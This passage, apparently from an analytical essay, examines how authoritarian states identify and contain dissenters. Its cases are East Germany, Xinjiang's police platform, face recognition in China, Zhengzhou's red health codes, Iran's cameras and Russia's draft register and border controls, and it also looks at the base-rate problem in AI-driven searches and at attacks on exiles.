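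However, most of the Stasi's staff did not spend their days reading, so a model could not simply have replaced them. The calculation leaves out the cost of collecting what people said. Collecting it was much of the work in East Germany, where people said the most revealing things in kitchens and bars. A government today gets much of this material more cheaply because people type it into their phones, but it still has to access and store the messages. Officers would also have to check the model's answers. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, they would have 16,000 innocent people to look into daily.

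Using AI to read surveillance material would not ensure that the state made arrests. In the autumn of 1989 the Stasi still had its cells, weapons and files. Some of its leaders considered declaring a state of emergency, but the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, would not discuss it. When citizens came to occupy the Stasi's offices that winter, the armed officers inside did not resist.

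## China and Iran: searching a whole population for dissenters

A government able to read everyone's messages would still have to work out which of the writers were dissenters. Ory, the inquisitor who pursued Servetus, started with an accusation and a name, but a government searching a whole population has neither, and most of the people it searches have no wish to challenge it. A dissenter the state does not yet suspect is still at the first of the five steps, staying unidentified, and has so far relied on going unnoticed among millions of others. China has built enormous systems for finding such people, and Iran has put cameras in its streets to catch women who break its dress code.

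### Ten threats in a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better AI will not make such searches reliable. They accept that software can confirm a known suspect's identity, but picking out opponents whom nobody suspects is harder. As with face search, officials have to set a threshold for the software's scores. A low threshold angers the innocent people it flags, and a high one misses opponents. They call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", because a ruler can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

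The problem is worst when the base rate is low, meaning that very few people have the trait the software is meant to detect. In their example, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the government. If this means that it flags 99 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will find about ten threats and produce about 10,000 false positives. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a threat. If each case took an officer half a day, 20 officers would need a year to check them all.

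Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." That is true of a single test with a fixed error rate. But the police can run a second check on the 10,000 before acting, just as a doctor who screens patients for a rare disease runs further tests before operating. If the second check is also 99 per cent accurate, and makes its mistakes independently of the first, about 100 innocent people will remain.

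| Independent checks, each 99% accurate | Real threats still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a threat by 99. In a country of 1.4 billion, the first check would wrongly flag 14 million people, the second would reduce that to 140,000, and the third to 1,400.

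The second check used to be the expensive one because people had to do it. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt to identify a forum user with a language model. At that price, a model could review all 10,000 cases for $10,000 to $40,000. Cheap review greatly weakens the argument from rare events, as long as the checks are independent.

Two checks that use the same records tend to be wrong about the same people. Suppose one in ten of the 10,000 innocent people flagged by the first check has something on file, such as phone calls abroad, that would mislead any reviewer. The second check would wrongly flag those 1,000 people and 1 per cent of the other 9,000, leaving 1,090 false positives instead of the 100 expected if the two checks' errors were unrelated. A third check of the same records would still leave about 1,000. To clear these people, reviewers would need new evidence,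 such as whom they called.

The 99 per cent figure is also generous. To measure how many threats a system misses, its developers would need to know who the hidden opponents are, which is what the government is trying to find out. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour once they learn what the software looks for, and that local officials falsify the data it depends on. Xinjiang, in north-west China, provides evidence on both points.

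### The Xinjiang police platform

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. Since late 2016 the authorities there have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide whom to investigate. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials use to access the platform, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The resulting report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes what they found. They could not log in or examine the central system, so they learned more about what officials entered and received than about how the platform reached its results.

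The platform gathers data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that record the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. It also tracks people's use of electricity and petrol stations. Officials add details such as blood type, car colour and height to the nearest centimetre, and the system links everything to each person's national identity number. It flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, use more electricity than normal or leave their home district without permission. The app lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, and treats avoiding the front door as a warning sign. When the platform flags someone, it sends an officer to investigate and report back.

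Much of the surveillance in Xinjiang seems to run on simple if-then rules. For example, if a driver is not the car's registered owner, an officer must find out why. Xinjiang is therefore a poor test of how well modern AI could pick out dissenters, though it does show how officials behave when software gives them thousands of suspects.

A leaked police bulletin, translated into English in Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), shows that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017.

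| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Outcome not given | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" meant detention in a political camp. Officials sent 22 people there for each one they held on criminal grounds. Another leaked bulletin, Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 20* (2019), gives the rule they followed. If they could not yet rule out a suspicion, they were to put the person into "concentrated training" and investigate further. The government therefore knowingly detained people before establishing whether they were dangerous.

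The June bulletin also explains why officials had trouble checking some people. Some had moved away or had phones that were not registered in their real names. Others were using someone else's papers, occasionally a dead person's. False papers had defeated Philip II's clerks too, but the authorities in Xinjiang told their officers to treat anyone they could not check as a greater danger and to keep looking.

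### What the platform counted as suspicious

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures. The platform flagged one woman on the list for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When researchers rang the number, her sister answered. A second check of the same records would repeat this error. A language model reading the woman's file would have found four foreign calls too, unless it also had the content of the calls or some way to establish who had made them.

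The vast majority of people on the list seem to have done nothing illegal. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about a tenth of the detentions but accused none of those people of violence. About four in five of them were detained because of something a relative had done. Other reasons for detention included being "generally untrustworthy" and being born in 1980 or later.

In 2019 an official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that his colleagues at first detained people for specific acts, such as spreading terrorist videos. Then their superiors set quotas, and "we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later the officials grew tired and began to fake their checks. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in his fields, and record that he had. *From Democracies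 to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compared six AI systems in different countries, also found that the people who were supposed to check a system's output often did not do so properly, in which case human oversight had little effect.

This supports the claim of Anastasopoulos and Lian that officials corrupt the data. A more capable model would still have read thousands of reports of villagers working quietly in their fields. The same evidence gives much weaker support to their claim that false positives hurt a government politically. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people, as many as one in thirteen of the region's Turkic Muslims. Those who suffered were mainly the detainees and their families, and exhausted officials who wanted to leave their jobs. A high rate of false positives restrains a government only if it needs the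 goodwill of the people it is searching, or at least lacks the means to lock up so many of them.

The evidence is also mixed on whether people can adapt to surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect people to leave their phones at home, use coded language and avoid whatever the software is known to look for. But in Aksu, reasons for detention included repeatedly switching off a phone and installing a program to hide one's internet use. A person who can't be tracked stands out if nearly everyone else can be. Evasion works better when many people do it together, or when it looks like ordinary behaviour.

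Chinese internet users long avoided censorship with puns such as "river crab", which sounds like the word for "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship. Filters let the phrase through until a human moderator noticed it. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, newer models can recognise such wordplay, as well as sarcasm and text hidden in a distorted image. Users can invent new codes, but each one has to be clear enough for strangers to understand, and a model can learn it from the same posts those strangers read.

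In Xinjiang, people were afraid even when the platform could not detect what they did. One former resident told Human Rights Watch that people did not know which apps or websites the authorities considered unlawful. Many others said they avoided discussing anything of substance in calls or messages. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates would behave because a guard might be watching. They expect the bluff to fail when people see the technology make mistakes. In Xinjiang, though, anyone the software wrongly flagged was likely to be sent to a camp, so its mistakes gave people another reason to be afraid.

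### Pei's informers

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that outsiders overrate China's surveillance technology. He writes in China Leadership Monitor that "the backbone of the system actually is labor and organization". Local officials and informers have to verify where particular people are, and the party has to coordinate their work. About 16 million Chinese citizens act as informers, according to the American radio station WBUR (2024), which interviewed Pei about his book on the subject.

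His figures allow a comparison with East Germany. China's domestic security agency has perhaps 100,000 agents, and there are about 2 million uniformed police, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). A secret police as large relative to the population as the Stasi would need 8.4 million people, so China seems to have roughly one-eightieth as many secret police per head as East Germany had. But its 16 million informers are a little over 1 per cent of the population, almost exactly the Stasi's proportion. The comparison is loose, since "informer" covers very different levels of activity in both countries, and ordinary Chinese police and officials do work that the Stasi kept for itself.

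Much of this labour goes into watching people the state has already listed. Pei estimates that about 1 per cent of the population is under routine surveillance. The lists include former soldiers, members of banned religious groups and people who repeatedly petition the government. For everyone else, the state relies on someone noticing and reporting them, as East Germany did.

Cameras can help spot some dissenters. The Insider reports that China has more than 600 million cameras and describes software that raises an alarm when a crowd forms in an unusual place, someone unfolds a banner or several people already on a watch list follow the same route. Watrix, a Chinese company, sells a program that recognises people by their walk at up to 50 metres with "more than 90%" accuracy. An error rate close to 10 per cent would produce hundreds of mistakes in a crowd of several thousand. These programs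 find people who have begun to act in public or are already on a list, but they would not find someone who writes at home and has told nobody.

### Face recognition and later protests

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether police purchases of face recognition reduce unrest. They took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition software. They matched the events to the purchases by prefecture, the level of government below a province.

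The police bought more face recognition software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This makes it hard to measure whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most unrest buy the most software. A simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protests.

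To get round this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not what the police bought the year before. From 18 measurements, including rain, thunder and wind, a statistical procedure selected the combinations that best predicted unrest, particularly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers then estimated an equation that, leaving out the controls, has this form:

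unrest = a × (police AI bought earlier) + b × (weather that favours unrest) + c × (that weather × police AI bought earlier)

If *c* is negative, the same weather produces less unrest where the police have more AI. They estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23, so an increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the weather's effect by a quarter. For combined purchases of AI and high-resolution cameras, they report a reduction of half, although their coefficients of 0.91 and −0.57 imply a little over 60 per cent. Cameras without the software had no such effect. Neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks, so the result probably does not just reflect local governments that were better run or fonder of technology.

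The estimate for AI alone is imprecise. In two of the four versions of the test, it is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually accept. The weather was close to random, but the police chose how much software to buy, and a force that buys face recognition may also become more repressive in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and the ambitions of local leaders, and none accounted for the result. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

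Their results also complicate Pei's view. Police forces that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs. The software can therefore replace at least some of the labour that Pei considers the backbone of the system.

The study measures how often people protested. Fewer protests could mean that the police had caught the organisers or that others stayed at home for fear of the cameras, and either would help the government. But face recognition identifies people who have shown their faces in public, so the result is weak evidence about whether the police could find an anonymous writer. The data also end before language models became good enough to help the police do so.

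### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, tried to prevent a protest. Four rural banks had frozen their customers' savings in April, and depositors were travelling to the city to demand their money. During the pandemic everyone in China needed a health code, a coloured signal on their phone, to enter public places. A green code let them in, while a red one was supposed to mean that they had Covid or had been in close contact with someone who did.

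In June the depositors' codes turned red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* gives the official count as 1,317 people, 446 of them already in Zhengzhou. The rest found out when they scanned the city's code from home. One woman said the codes of four relatives registered at her address had also turned red. Two officials in the city's epidemic department made the decision and ordered three others, including an employee of the Big Data Bureau, to carry it out. Phoebe Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the purpose was to prevent the depositors from protesting.

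The officials needed only a list of the banks' customers and a system built for another purpose to restrict the movements of more than a thousand people. Their superiors never explained how the officials had obtained the names. With the list, they did not have to predict who might be dangerous, and false positives were not much of a problem because, apart from relatives, nearly everyone on it had a grievance. The police did not have to stop anyone on the road either, because the depositors could not use the places that checked their codes.

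The red codes still failed to stop the depositors from protesting. The depositors realised at once what had happened, the story became national news, and the codes turned green again. The authorities punished all five officials. Feng (2022) reported in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* that some codes changed back to red in early July. On 10 July hundreds of depositors held up banners outside a branch of the central bank in Zhengzhou. Macau Daily Times (2022) reported that they faced off with the police, who roughed up some of the protesters while taking them away. The officials had applied the same obvious penalty to so many people that nobody could mistake it for a medical precaution. If the officials had targeted only a dozen organisers, each organiser might have taken the red code for an error.

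Anastasopoulos and Lian see the affair as part of a cycle they call "threshold whiplash", in which the government tightened its controls until false positives and abuses caused too much anger, then abruptly loosened them. In November 2022 people in several cities protested against the Covid rules, many holding up blank sheets of paper so that they could not be accused of writing anything forbidden. The government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December.

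The events did happen in that order, but they are weak evidence about the limits of prediction. Lockdowns confined whole neighbourhoods regardless of how an algorithm had rated the people in them, and officials deliberately turned the depositors' codes red. A more accurate system would not have prevented either grievance. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite as evidence a rule that, since 2022, has required internet companies to register details of their recommendation algorithms with the government. That rule covers commercial platforms and does not show how the police set their own thresholds.

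The blank-paper protesters had tried to hide their faces with masks and hats, but the authorities later detained or pressured some of them. Even Pei, who usually plays down the role of technology, thought that the system's power was "on full display" that month. His 2024 essay, *It's Not the Tech That Empowers Big Brother in Beijing*, still attributes most of that power to informers. The government had not prevented the protests, but it could now look for people it had not suspected before they joined one.

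### Iran's cameras and the uprising of January 2026

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair and bodies in public. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests, which began in 2022, the government installed street cameras with AI software to detect women who did not comply. The Insider reports that FindFace, a Russian face recognition program, has appeared in Iran, and that Russia shared technology with an Iranian mobile operator to help build a system for recording calls, messages and internet use.

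Searching for rare offenders can produce mostly false alerts, but this problem hardly applies to the dress code. An uncovered head is visible to any camera, and many women were breaking the rule, so most alerts could be correct. Women kept breaking the rule anyway, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. When so many people openly defy a law, a government that can identify them all still needs the staff, courts and political support to punish them. Automatic fines or blocked services would reduce that work, but they would also give a large part of the population a shared grievance, as the red codes did in Zhengzhou.

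In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 of Iran's provinces, in the largest protests since the revolution of 1979. The cameras did not prevent the protests. The government stopped the uprising by mass killing, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand". They cite no source for the number and give no lower estimate, so it is better read as an indication of scale than as a count.

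They take the uprising as evidence that surveillance had failed, and it clearly had not kept Iranians quiet. But nobody knows how many smaller protests the cameras had discouraged in earlier years, the effect that Beraja and colleagues found in China. The outcome in January also depended on more than surveillance, because Iran's rulers had forces that were willing to shoot and, unlike East Germany's leaders in 1989, used them.

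The uprising also does not rule out that Iran could find individual critics. Police cannot identify and arrest a crowd of millions on the spot, but for months afterwards they can compare faces in recordings with the photographs on identity documents. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI is good at this task of naming particular people from their pictures. Many people who had never attracted official attention before January could become suspects this way, and their safety would then depend on leaving the country before the police reached them.

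## Russia since 2022: automatic penalties and an open border

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hundreds of thousands of its citizens have moved abroad, many of them opponents of the war. The government let them go, although its officers inspect passports at every airport and can now check men of draft age against a national database. Unlike East Germany, which stopped almost everyone to keep the people it needed, Russia leaves its border open and stops particular people there. A dissenter's chance of completing the second step, leaving, therefore depends on whether the government has put his name on a list.

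### How the draft register works

The best-documented list is the military draft register. Most of the men on it are not dissenters, but it shows how a government can use a database entry to stop one particular person from leaving the country.

In September 2022 Vladimir Putin ordered a "partial mobilisation" of reservists. According to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense’* (2026), men could easily avoid it by going abroad, or by staying at home and ignoring the summons. The maximum fine for ignoring a summons was 3,000 roubles, then about $50. Officials had to deliver draft papers by hand, so a man who couldn't be found could often avoid them.

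Putin signed a law in April 2023 that created electronic summonses and a central register. *Delivery of conscription summonses*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), sets out the rules. Once an enlistment office enters a summons in the register, the man summoned may not leave Russia. Seven days later the summons legally counts as delivered, whether or not he has read it. If he has not appeared within 20 days of the date on the summons, he also loses the right to drive, borrow money, register property or a vehicle, or set up as a sole trader. According to Zakirova (2024), the authorities must lift all these restrictions within 24 hours of his reporting to the enlistment office. The travel ban begins a week before the summons counts as delivered, which helps to explain why some men first hear of it at the airport.

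EUAA's *Electronic military register* lists addresses, education, employment, health, tax, pensions, property and court history among the data the register is meant to hold. Hospitals, universities and the interior ministry have supplied information for it. Border officers check for a summons when a man tries to leave the country, and the system automatically notifies his enlistment office when he enters.

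The government introduced the system slowly. It began testing in three regions in September 2024. In May 2025, The Moscow Times' *Russian Army Fully Launches Digital Call-Up System* (2025) reported, citing a group that helps deserters, that the register was working nationwide. That report seems to have been premature. At the end of October 2025, the lawyer Artem Klyga knew of electronic summonses in only 20 regions. He told the EUAA that month that the authorities had not yet applied any penalty except the travel ban. Later reports date the full launch to March 2026.

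| Penalty | When it begins under the law | Known use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on leaving Russia | The day the summons enters the register | Border officers enforce it, with errors |
| Limits on driving and on registering vehicles, property or a business | 20 days after a missed appointment | At least one case, in Kaliningrad |
| Ban on loans | 20 days after a missed appointment | Not among the penalties in the Kaliningrad case |

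In the Kaliningrad case, reported by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, a conscript ignored a November 2025 summons to update his personal details. About 20 days after the missed appointment, the system generated a decision that imposed five restrictions at once.

Officials have since added checks beyond those at the border. In October 2026 the national chamber of notaries wrote to its regional branches about restrictions on men aged 18 to 30, and The Moscow Times' *Нотариусов обязали проверять воинский учет россиян призывного возраста* (2026) reports that notaries must now check these men's military registration. Enlistment offices also used to process conscripts in two seasons a year. Medical examinations and draft boards now run all year, although the army still collects recruits in spring and autumn (Galustyan, *С 1 октября стартует осенний призыв*, 2026). A man can therefore receive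 a summons, and a travel ban with it, in any month.

The same month, the state news agency TASS reported that the interior ministry could refuse foreign passports to men of draft age without a military ID. Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether this is a new rule. If officials apply it, some men will be unable to leave legally even if nobody has summoned them.

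These penalties follow from if-then rules like those the police platform in Xinjiang used, and none of them requires AI. The hard part was getting hospitals, universities and border posts to share their records.

### Mistakes at passport control

The fullest figures on how the ban works come from Idite Lesom ("Get Lost"), a group that helps Russians avoid the draft or desert. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Conscripts Increasingly Blocked From Leaving the Country, Rights Group Reports* summarises them. Between 18 and 31 August 2026, 73 conscripts who had tried to leave Russia directly contacted the group. Border officers let 50 through and turned back 23, nearly a third. The true share is probably much lower, because the men who contacted the group had a summons or some other reason to worry, and those who left without trouble had no need to contact it.

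Several of the 23 had no warning. One man checked the register before a flight from Moscow to Yerevan and found no ban, but the officer at passport control told him he could not leave. When he looked again a few minutes later, the ban had appeared. Another had lived in Indonesia for years, came home for two weeks and could not go back. A man from Novosibirsk persuaded his enlistment office to lift its ban, but officers stopped him again two days later because their own system still showed it.

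A clerk's error seems to have stopped one reservist from leaving Russia. The Moscow Times' *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решению военкоматов* (2026) describes a 24-year-old from the Rostov region who had finished his military service in 2024. He answered a summons in November 2025, and the enlistment office put a mobilisation order in his papers, but the register recorded that he had not appeared. On 2 September 2026, officers at Krasnodar airport handed him a notice that he could not leave the country. The enlistment office had made the decision itself, based on the false entry, so not all these bans are fully automatic. Idite Lesom knew of no earlier ban on a reservist and warned against concluding from one case that the government had begun to stop reservists in general.

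The system also misses people it is meant to stop. One conscript crossed the land border into Kazakhstan even though the register showed a ban against him. Huseyn Aliyev, a researcher whom the EUAA interviewed, knew of others who were able to leave in 2024 and 2025 because border officers could not see their summonses.

Neighbouring states offer another way out, as Hungary did for East Germans in 1989. Travellers to Belarus do not normally face full passport control, so some men go to Minsk and fly from there. In April 2026 officers stopped a conscript from St Petersburg as he tried to leave through Belarus. The Movement of Conscientious Objectors, another Russian group, took this as evidence that the two countries had begun to share draft data. Of 11 conscripts who later contacted Idite Lesom about this route, only four got away. Eleven cases are very few, but they suggest that Belarus is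 no longer a dependable route.

A man can also avoid the checkpoints. Meduza's *How Russian soldiers are escaping Putin’s war* (2026) tells the stories of deserters who fled the front and crossed the border illegally, some of them through forest. Idite Lesom helped all of them and all of them succeeded, so their stories don't show how many others failed. Published accounts of conscripts at the border rarely mention bribery, which got so many of the Swiss publishers' crates into France. People who have paid an officer have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the few mentions are not evidence that bribery is rare.

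### Counting the people who left

Russia does not publish how many of the people who left after the invasion are still abroad, so researchers have to rely on data from the countries they moved to. In July 2024 The Bell, an independent Russian business outlet, used migration data from nearly 70 countries and statements by their officials to count at least 650,000 people who had left and not returned. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) lists The Bell's largest national totals as 110,000 in Armenia, about 80,000 each in Kazakhstan and Israel, and 73,500 in Georgia. The Bell could not establish how many of those who moved to Israel had since gone back.

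Other estimates are higher. *Russian Emigration Patterns during the Russia-Ukraine War*, a collection of interviews from Stanford University, says most estimates fall between 500,000 and one million and calls this the largest wave of emigration since 1917. PONARS Eurasia, a network of academics, gives more than 1.3 million. Its memo opens with two anti-war activists from Tatarstan who fled after threats of prosecution, and says that similar experiences drove the rest to leave. That is probably not true of most of them, since many left because they feared an economic collapse or a call-up, without having been threatened personally.

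The totals also differ because some people return and leave again. Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites the OutRush survey of emigrants, in which 16 per cent of respondents had gone back to Russia between March and September 2022, but around 80 per cent of those had emigrated again. The Russian authorities maintain that most people who left out of fear have come home, but Mironenko, in *Are Russia’s war emigrants heading home?*, reports that OutRush found no more than 8 per cent had returned since the summer of 2023. None of these surveys has a fully representative sample, because nobody has a list of emigrants to sample from.

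Far fewer people left Russia in 2026 than in 2022. Litvinova (2026), in *Russians are still fleeing abroad, citing fears of a new mobilization*, found no queues at the border and no shortage of plane tickets, though Kovcheg, a group that helps emigrants, received nearly eight times as many enquiries in August as in May.

### Why leave the border open?

The Russian government has an obvious reason to let its critics go. People who leave cannot protest at home, as Hirschman pointed out about East Germany, and the Russians who left were unusually likely to have protested. The Stanford interviews describe them as younger and better educated than the average Russian, and more politically motivated than earlier waves of emigrants. In *Russia's Recent Emigrants*, Bouchet and Burakova (2025) start from the fact that many of them support democracy, and ask whether they can still contribute to change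 from abroad. Even a loud critic in Tbilisi may be less trouble for the government than a quiet one in Moscow, who has friends and colleagues there and can protest in the street.

Russia can also withstand the loss more easily than East Germany could. About 2.7 million people left East Germany before the Wall, roughly 15 per cent of its population of some 18 million. The Bell's figure is under half of one per cent of Russia's 145 million people, and even 1.3 million would be less than one per cent. Losses on this scale do not threaten to empty the country, but they are still damaging because many of those who left were skilled workers who could do their jobs from anywhere.

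Closing the border would also cause problems for the government. According to UNITED24 Media, between 19,000 and 20,000 people a day crossed at Verkhny Lars, the main road checkpoint between Russia and Georgia, in mid-August 2026. Most were presumably not fleeing, and they would have included lorry drivers, traders, tourists and people visiting relatives. A general ban would punish these people along with the conscripts, and loyal citizens would have reason to ask why their government no longer trusted them to come back. It would also frighten them. On 1 September Putin called talk of a new mobilisation "complete nonsense", but few Russians would have believed him if he had closed the airports that week. A physical barrier would be very hard to build and guard, because the border with Kazakhstan alone is about 7,600 kilometres long, more than five times the length of the border that divided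 Germany.

These are inferences from what the government stands to gain and lose. It may have been slow to act in 2022, when it had no register and the men left within weeks. But in the four years since, it has not introduced exit visas, which Soviet citizens needed to leave, and has instead been building a system that stops named people from leaving.

### A list instead of a wall

The Stasi could not stop people from fleeing through Hungary without disrupting ordinary holidays, because it had to guess which travellers meant to come back. A Russian border officer will turn back a man with a summons whether or not he plans to return, even if he is only going to Turkey for a week, and let the family behind him through.

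Selective closure avoids much of the political damage of a wall. Everyone in East Germany could see the Wall and nearly everyone lost something by it, so strangers shared a grievance about travel. When a man is stopped at Sheremetyevo airport because of the register, the other passengers lose nothing and have no reason to share his grievance. He may think there has been a mistake, as there sometimes has, and the quickest remedy is to report to the enlistment office, as the government wants. People who dislike the government can still leave instead of protesting.

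A government can also change a list much faster than it can build a wall. It could extend the ban from conscripts to reservists by changing a rule, and lift it a month later. But men who saw the list growing might leave before they were added to it. The rumours of August 2026 led thousands of Russians to look up residence rules abroad while they could still go.

A border list can stop only people the government has already identified, so a dissenter who writes anonymously can still leave, whereas the Berlin Wall stopped him along with everyone else. Better identification would weaken the protection that anonymity now gives him. Language models can already identify the people behind some anonymous accounts cheaply, and a government that used them could add hidden critics to the list before they had any reason to leave.

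Russia does not seem to have tried to hold its critics in this way. The two activists from Tatarstan were already known to the authorities when they left. Russia appears to have calculated, as East Germany did about pensioners, that its critics are of little use to it at home. That calculation would change if they began to do more harm from abroad than they could in Russia, and the equipment to stop them is already at passport control.

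### Cameras in the Moscow metro

A list can also stop people long before they reach the border. In August 2019 the activist Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing prison. Nobody detained him at the time, but the police found pictures of his protest on the messaging service Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro about a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a demonstration.

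Glukhin complained to the European Court of Human Rights. He could not prove that the police had used face recognition, since Russian law did not require them to record it. But the government did not clearly deny it, and the judges accepted that the police had used it both to identify him and to find him. In July 2023 the court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a landmark ruling against mass face recognition without strict legal safeguards. The ruling was somewhat narrower than that, because it concerned the technology's use against one peaceful protester and did not forbid it in general. The court could hear the case because the events took place before Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022. By the time of the ruling, Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments,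 so the precedent gave no protection to anyone in Moscow, though it may restrain police in France or Poland.

By then the police were also using the metro cameras before protests began. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, recorded dozens of people, many of them activists or journalists, whom officers stopped in the metro in 2022 on days when the authorities expected demonstrations. For this the police need only a watch list of people they already know, so they don't have to search the whole population for unknown opponents.

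Draft evaders now worry about the cameras too. In Meduza's *How to avoid military conscription and pressure to sign an army contract* (October 2026), Idite Lesom advises men in Moscow, St Petersburg and Nizhny Novgorod to keep out of the metro and walk or take taxis. National coverage is much patchier. The Insider reports that only about 7 per cent of Russia's 15 million cameras, or roughly a million, were connected to AI in May 2026. That is still enough to cover the ticket gates and station entrances of a few large cities, and a person who cannot use those gates will find it hard to get to work, let alone to an airport.

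### Sending work back to Russia

Exiled writers still have to reach readers at home, and the government is much less relaxed about that. Since 2025 it has repeatedly cut off mobile internet access, region by region, saying that Ukrainian drones can use the network to navigate. A shutdown also cuts off banking, taxis and shops, so in September 2025 the digital ministry published a list of approved services that would keep working, including the state services portal, Russian social networks and the large online marketplaces.

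During a shutdown, people in Russia can reach only the websites on a government-approved list, whereas travellers may leave the country unless the government has put them on its border list. Ordinary blocking gives an exiled publisher some time, because censors have to find each new address before they can block it. The Insider reports that the filtering equipment is not powerful enough to run complex AI models on all internet traffic as it passes. The authorities can still analyse traffic afterwards to produce lists of suspicious addresses. With an approved list, censors do not have to find new addresses, because these are blocked from the start.

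Many Russians get round ordinary blocks with a virtual private network, or VPN, which encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server abroad. Apple removed some VPN apps from its Russian store in July 2024 at the request of Roskomnadzor, the state internet regulator. In September 2025 Russia banned advertising for VPNs and introduced fines for deliberately searching for material on the official list of extremist works. During a shutdown a VPN generally fails, because the phone cannot reach the server abroad.

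These controls have become a reason to leave. A 28-year-old digital marketer whom Litvinova interviewed moved to Georgia in the summer of 2026 partly because of the internet restrictions, and said he would otherwise never have gone for more than several months. Meduza's *Rumors of another mobilization have pushed some Russians from contingency plans* (2026) also lists the restrictions among the reasons its readers gave for leaving.

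Exiles still reach some people inside Russia. Russia banned Meduza, which publishes from Latvia, as an "undesirable organisation" in January 2023, but in October 2026 it was still offering practical advice to men inside the country. Idite Lesom openly encourages soldiers to desert, and more than 85,000 people have used its services since September 2022, so it has remained fairly easy to find. Most of those people needed help with an urgent problem and would put up with a slow connection or a second VPN to get it. Someone who is only curious about an exiled journalist's view of the war has less reason to persist.

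## Language models in security offices and the pursuit of exiles

The fourth of the five steps is staying safe abroad. An exiled publisher such as Meduza can keep writing for readers at home only while its staff are safe. East Germany's kidnappers reached very few of the people who had left. Dozens of governments now try to silence critics abroad through violence, threats, spying or pressure on relatives, which researchers call transnational repression. In 2026, some of these governments' security offices were using commercial language models to help.

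### Counting attacks on exiles

The American organisation Freedom House has the best-known database of such attacks. Its *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression* reports that 48 governments committed 1,219 direct physical incidents in 103 countries between 2014 and 2024. Ten of those governments committed nearly 80 per cent of the incidents, and China alone committed 272.

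Freedom House (2021) defined an incident of this kind as one in which the home government physically reaches someone living abroad. This can mean detention, assault, physical intimidation, unlawful deportation, suspected assassination or rendition, which is seizing a person and taking them back without a proper legal process. The researchers collect cases from UN and government documents, human rights reports and news outlets they find credible.

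The latest update, *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), added 126 incidents for 2025 and put six more governments on the list, including those of Kenya, Tanzania and Georgia.

| Period covered | Incidents | Governments responsible | Host countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 608 | 31 | 79 |
| 2014–2024 | 1,219 | 48 | 103 |
| 2014–2025 | 1,375 | 54 | 107 |

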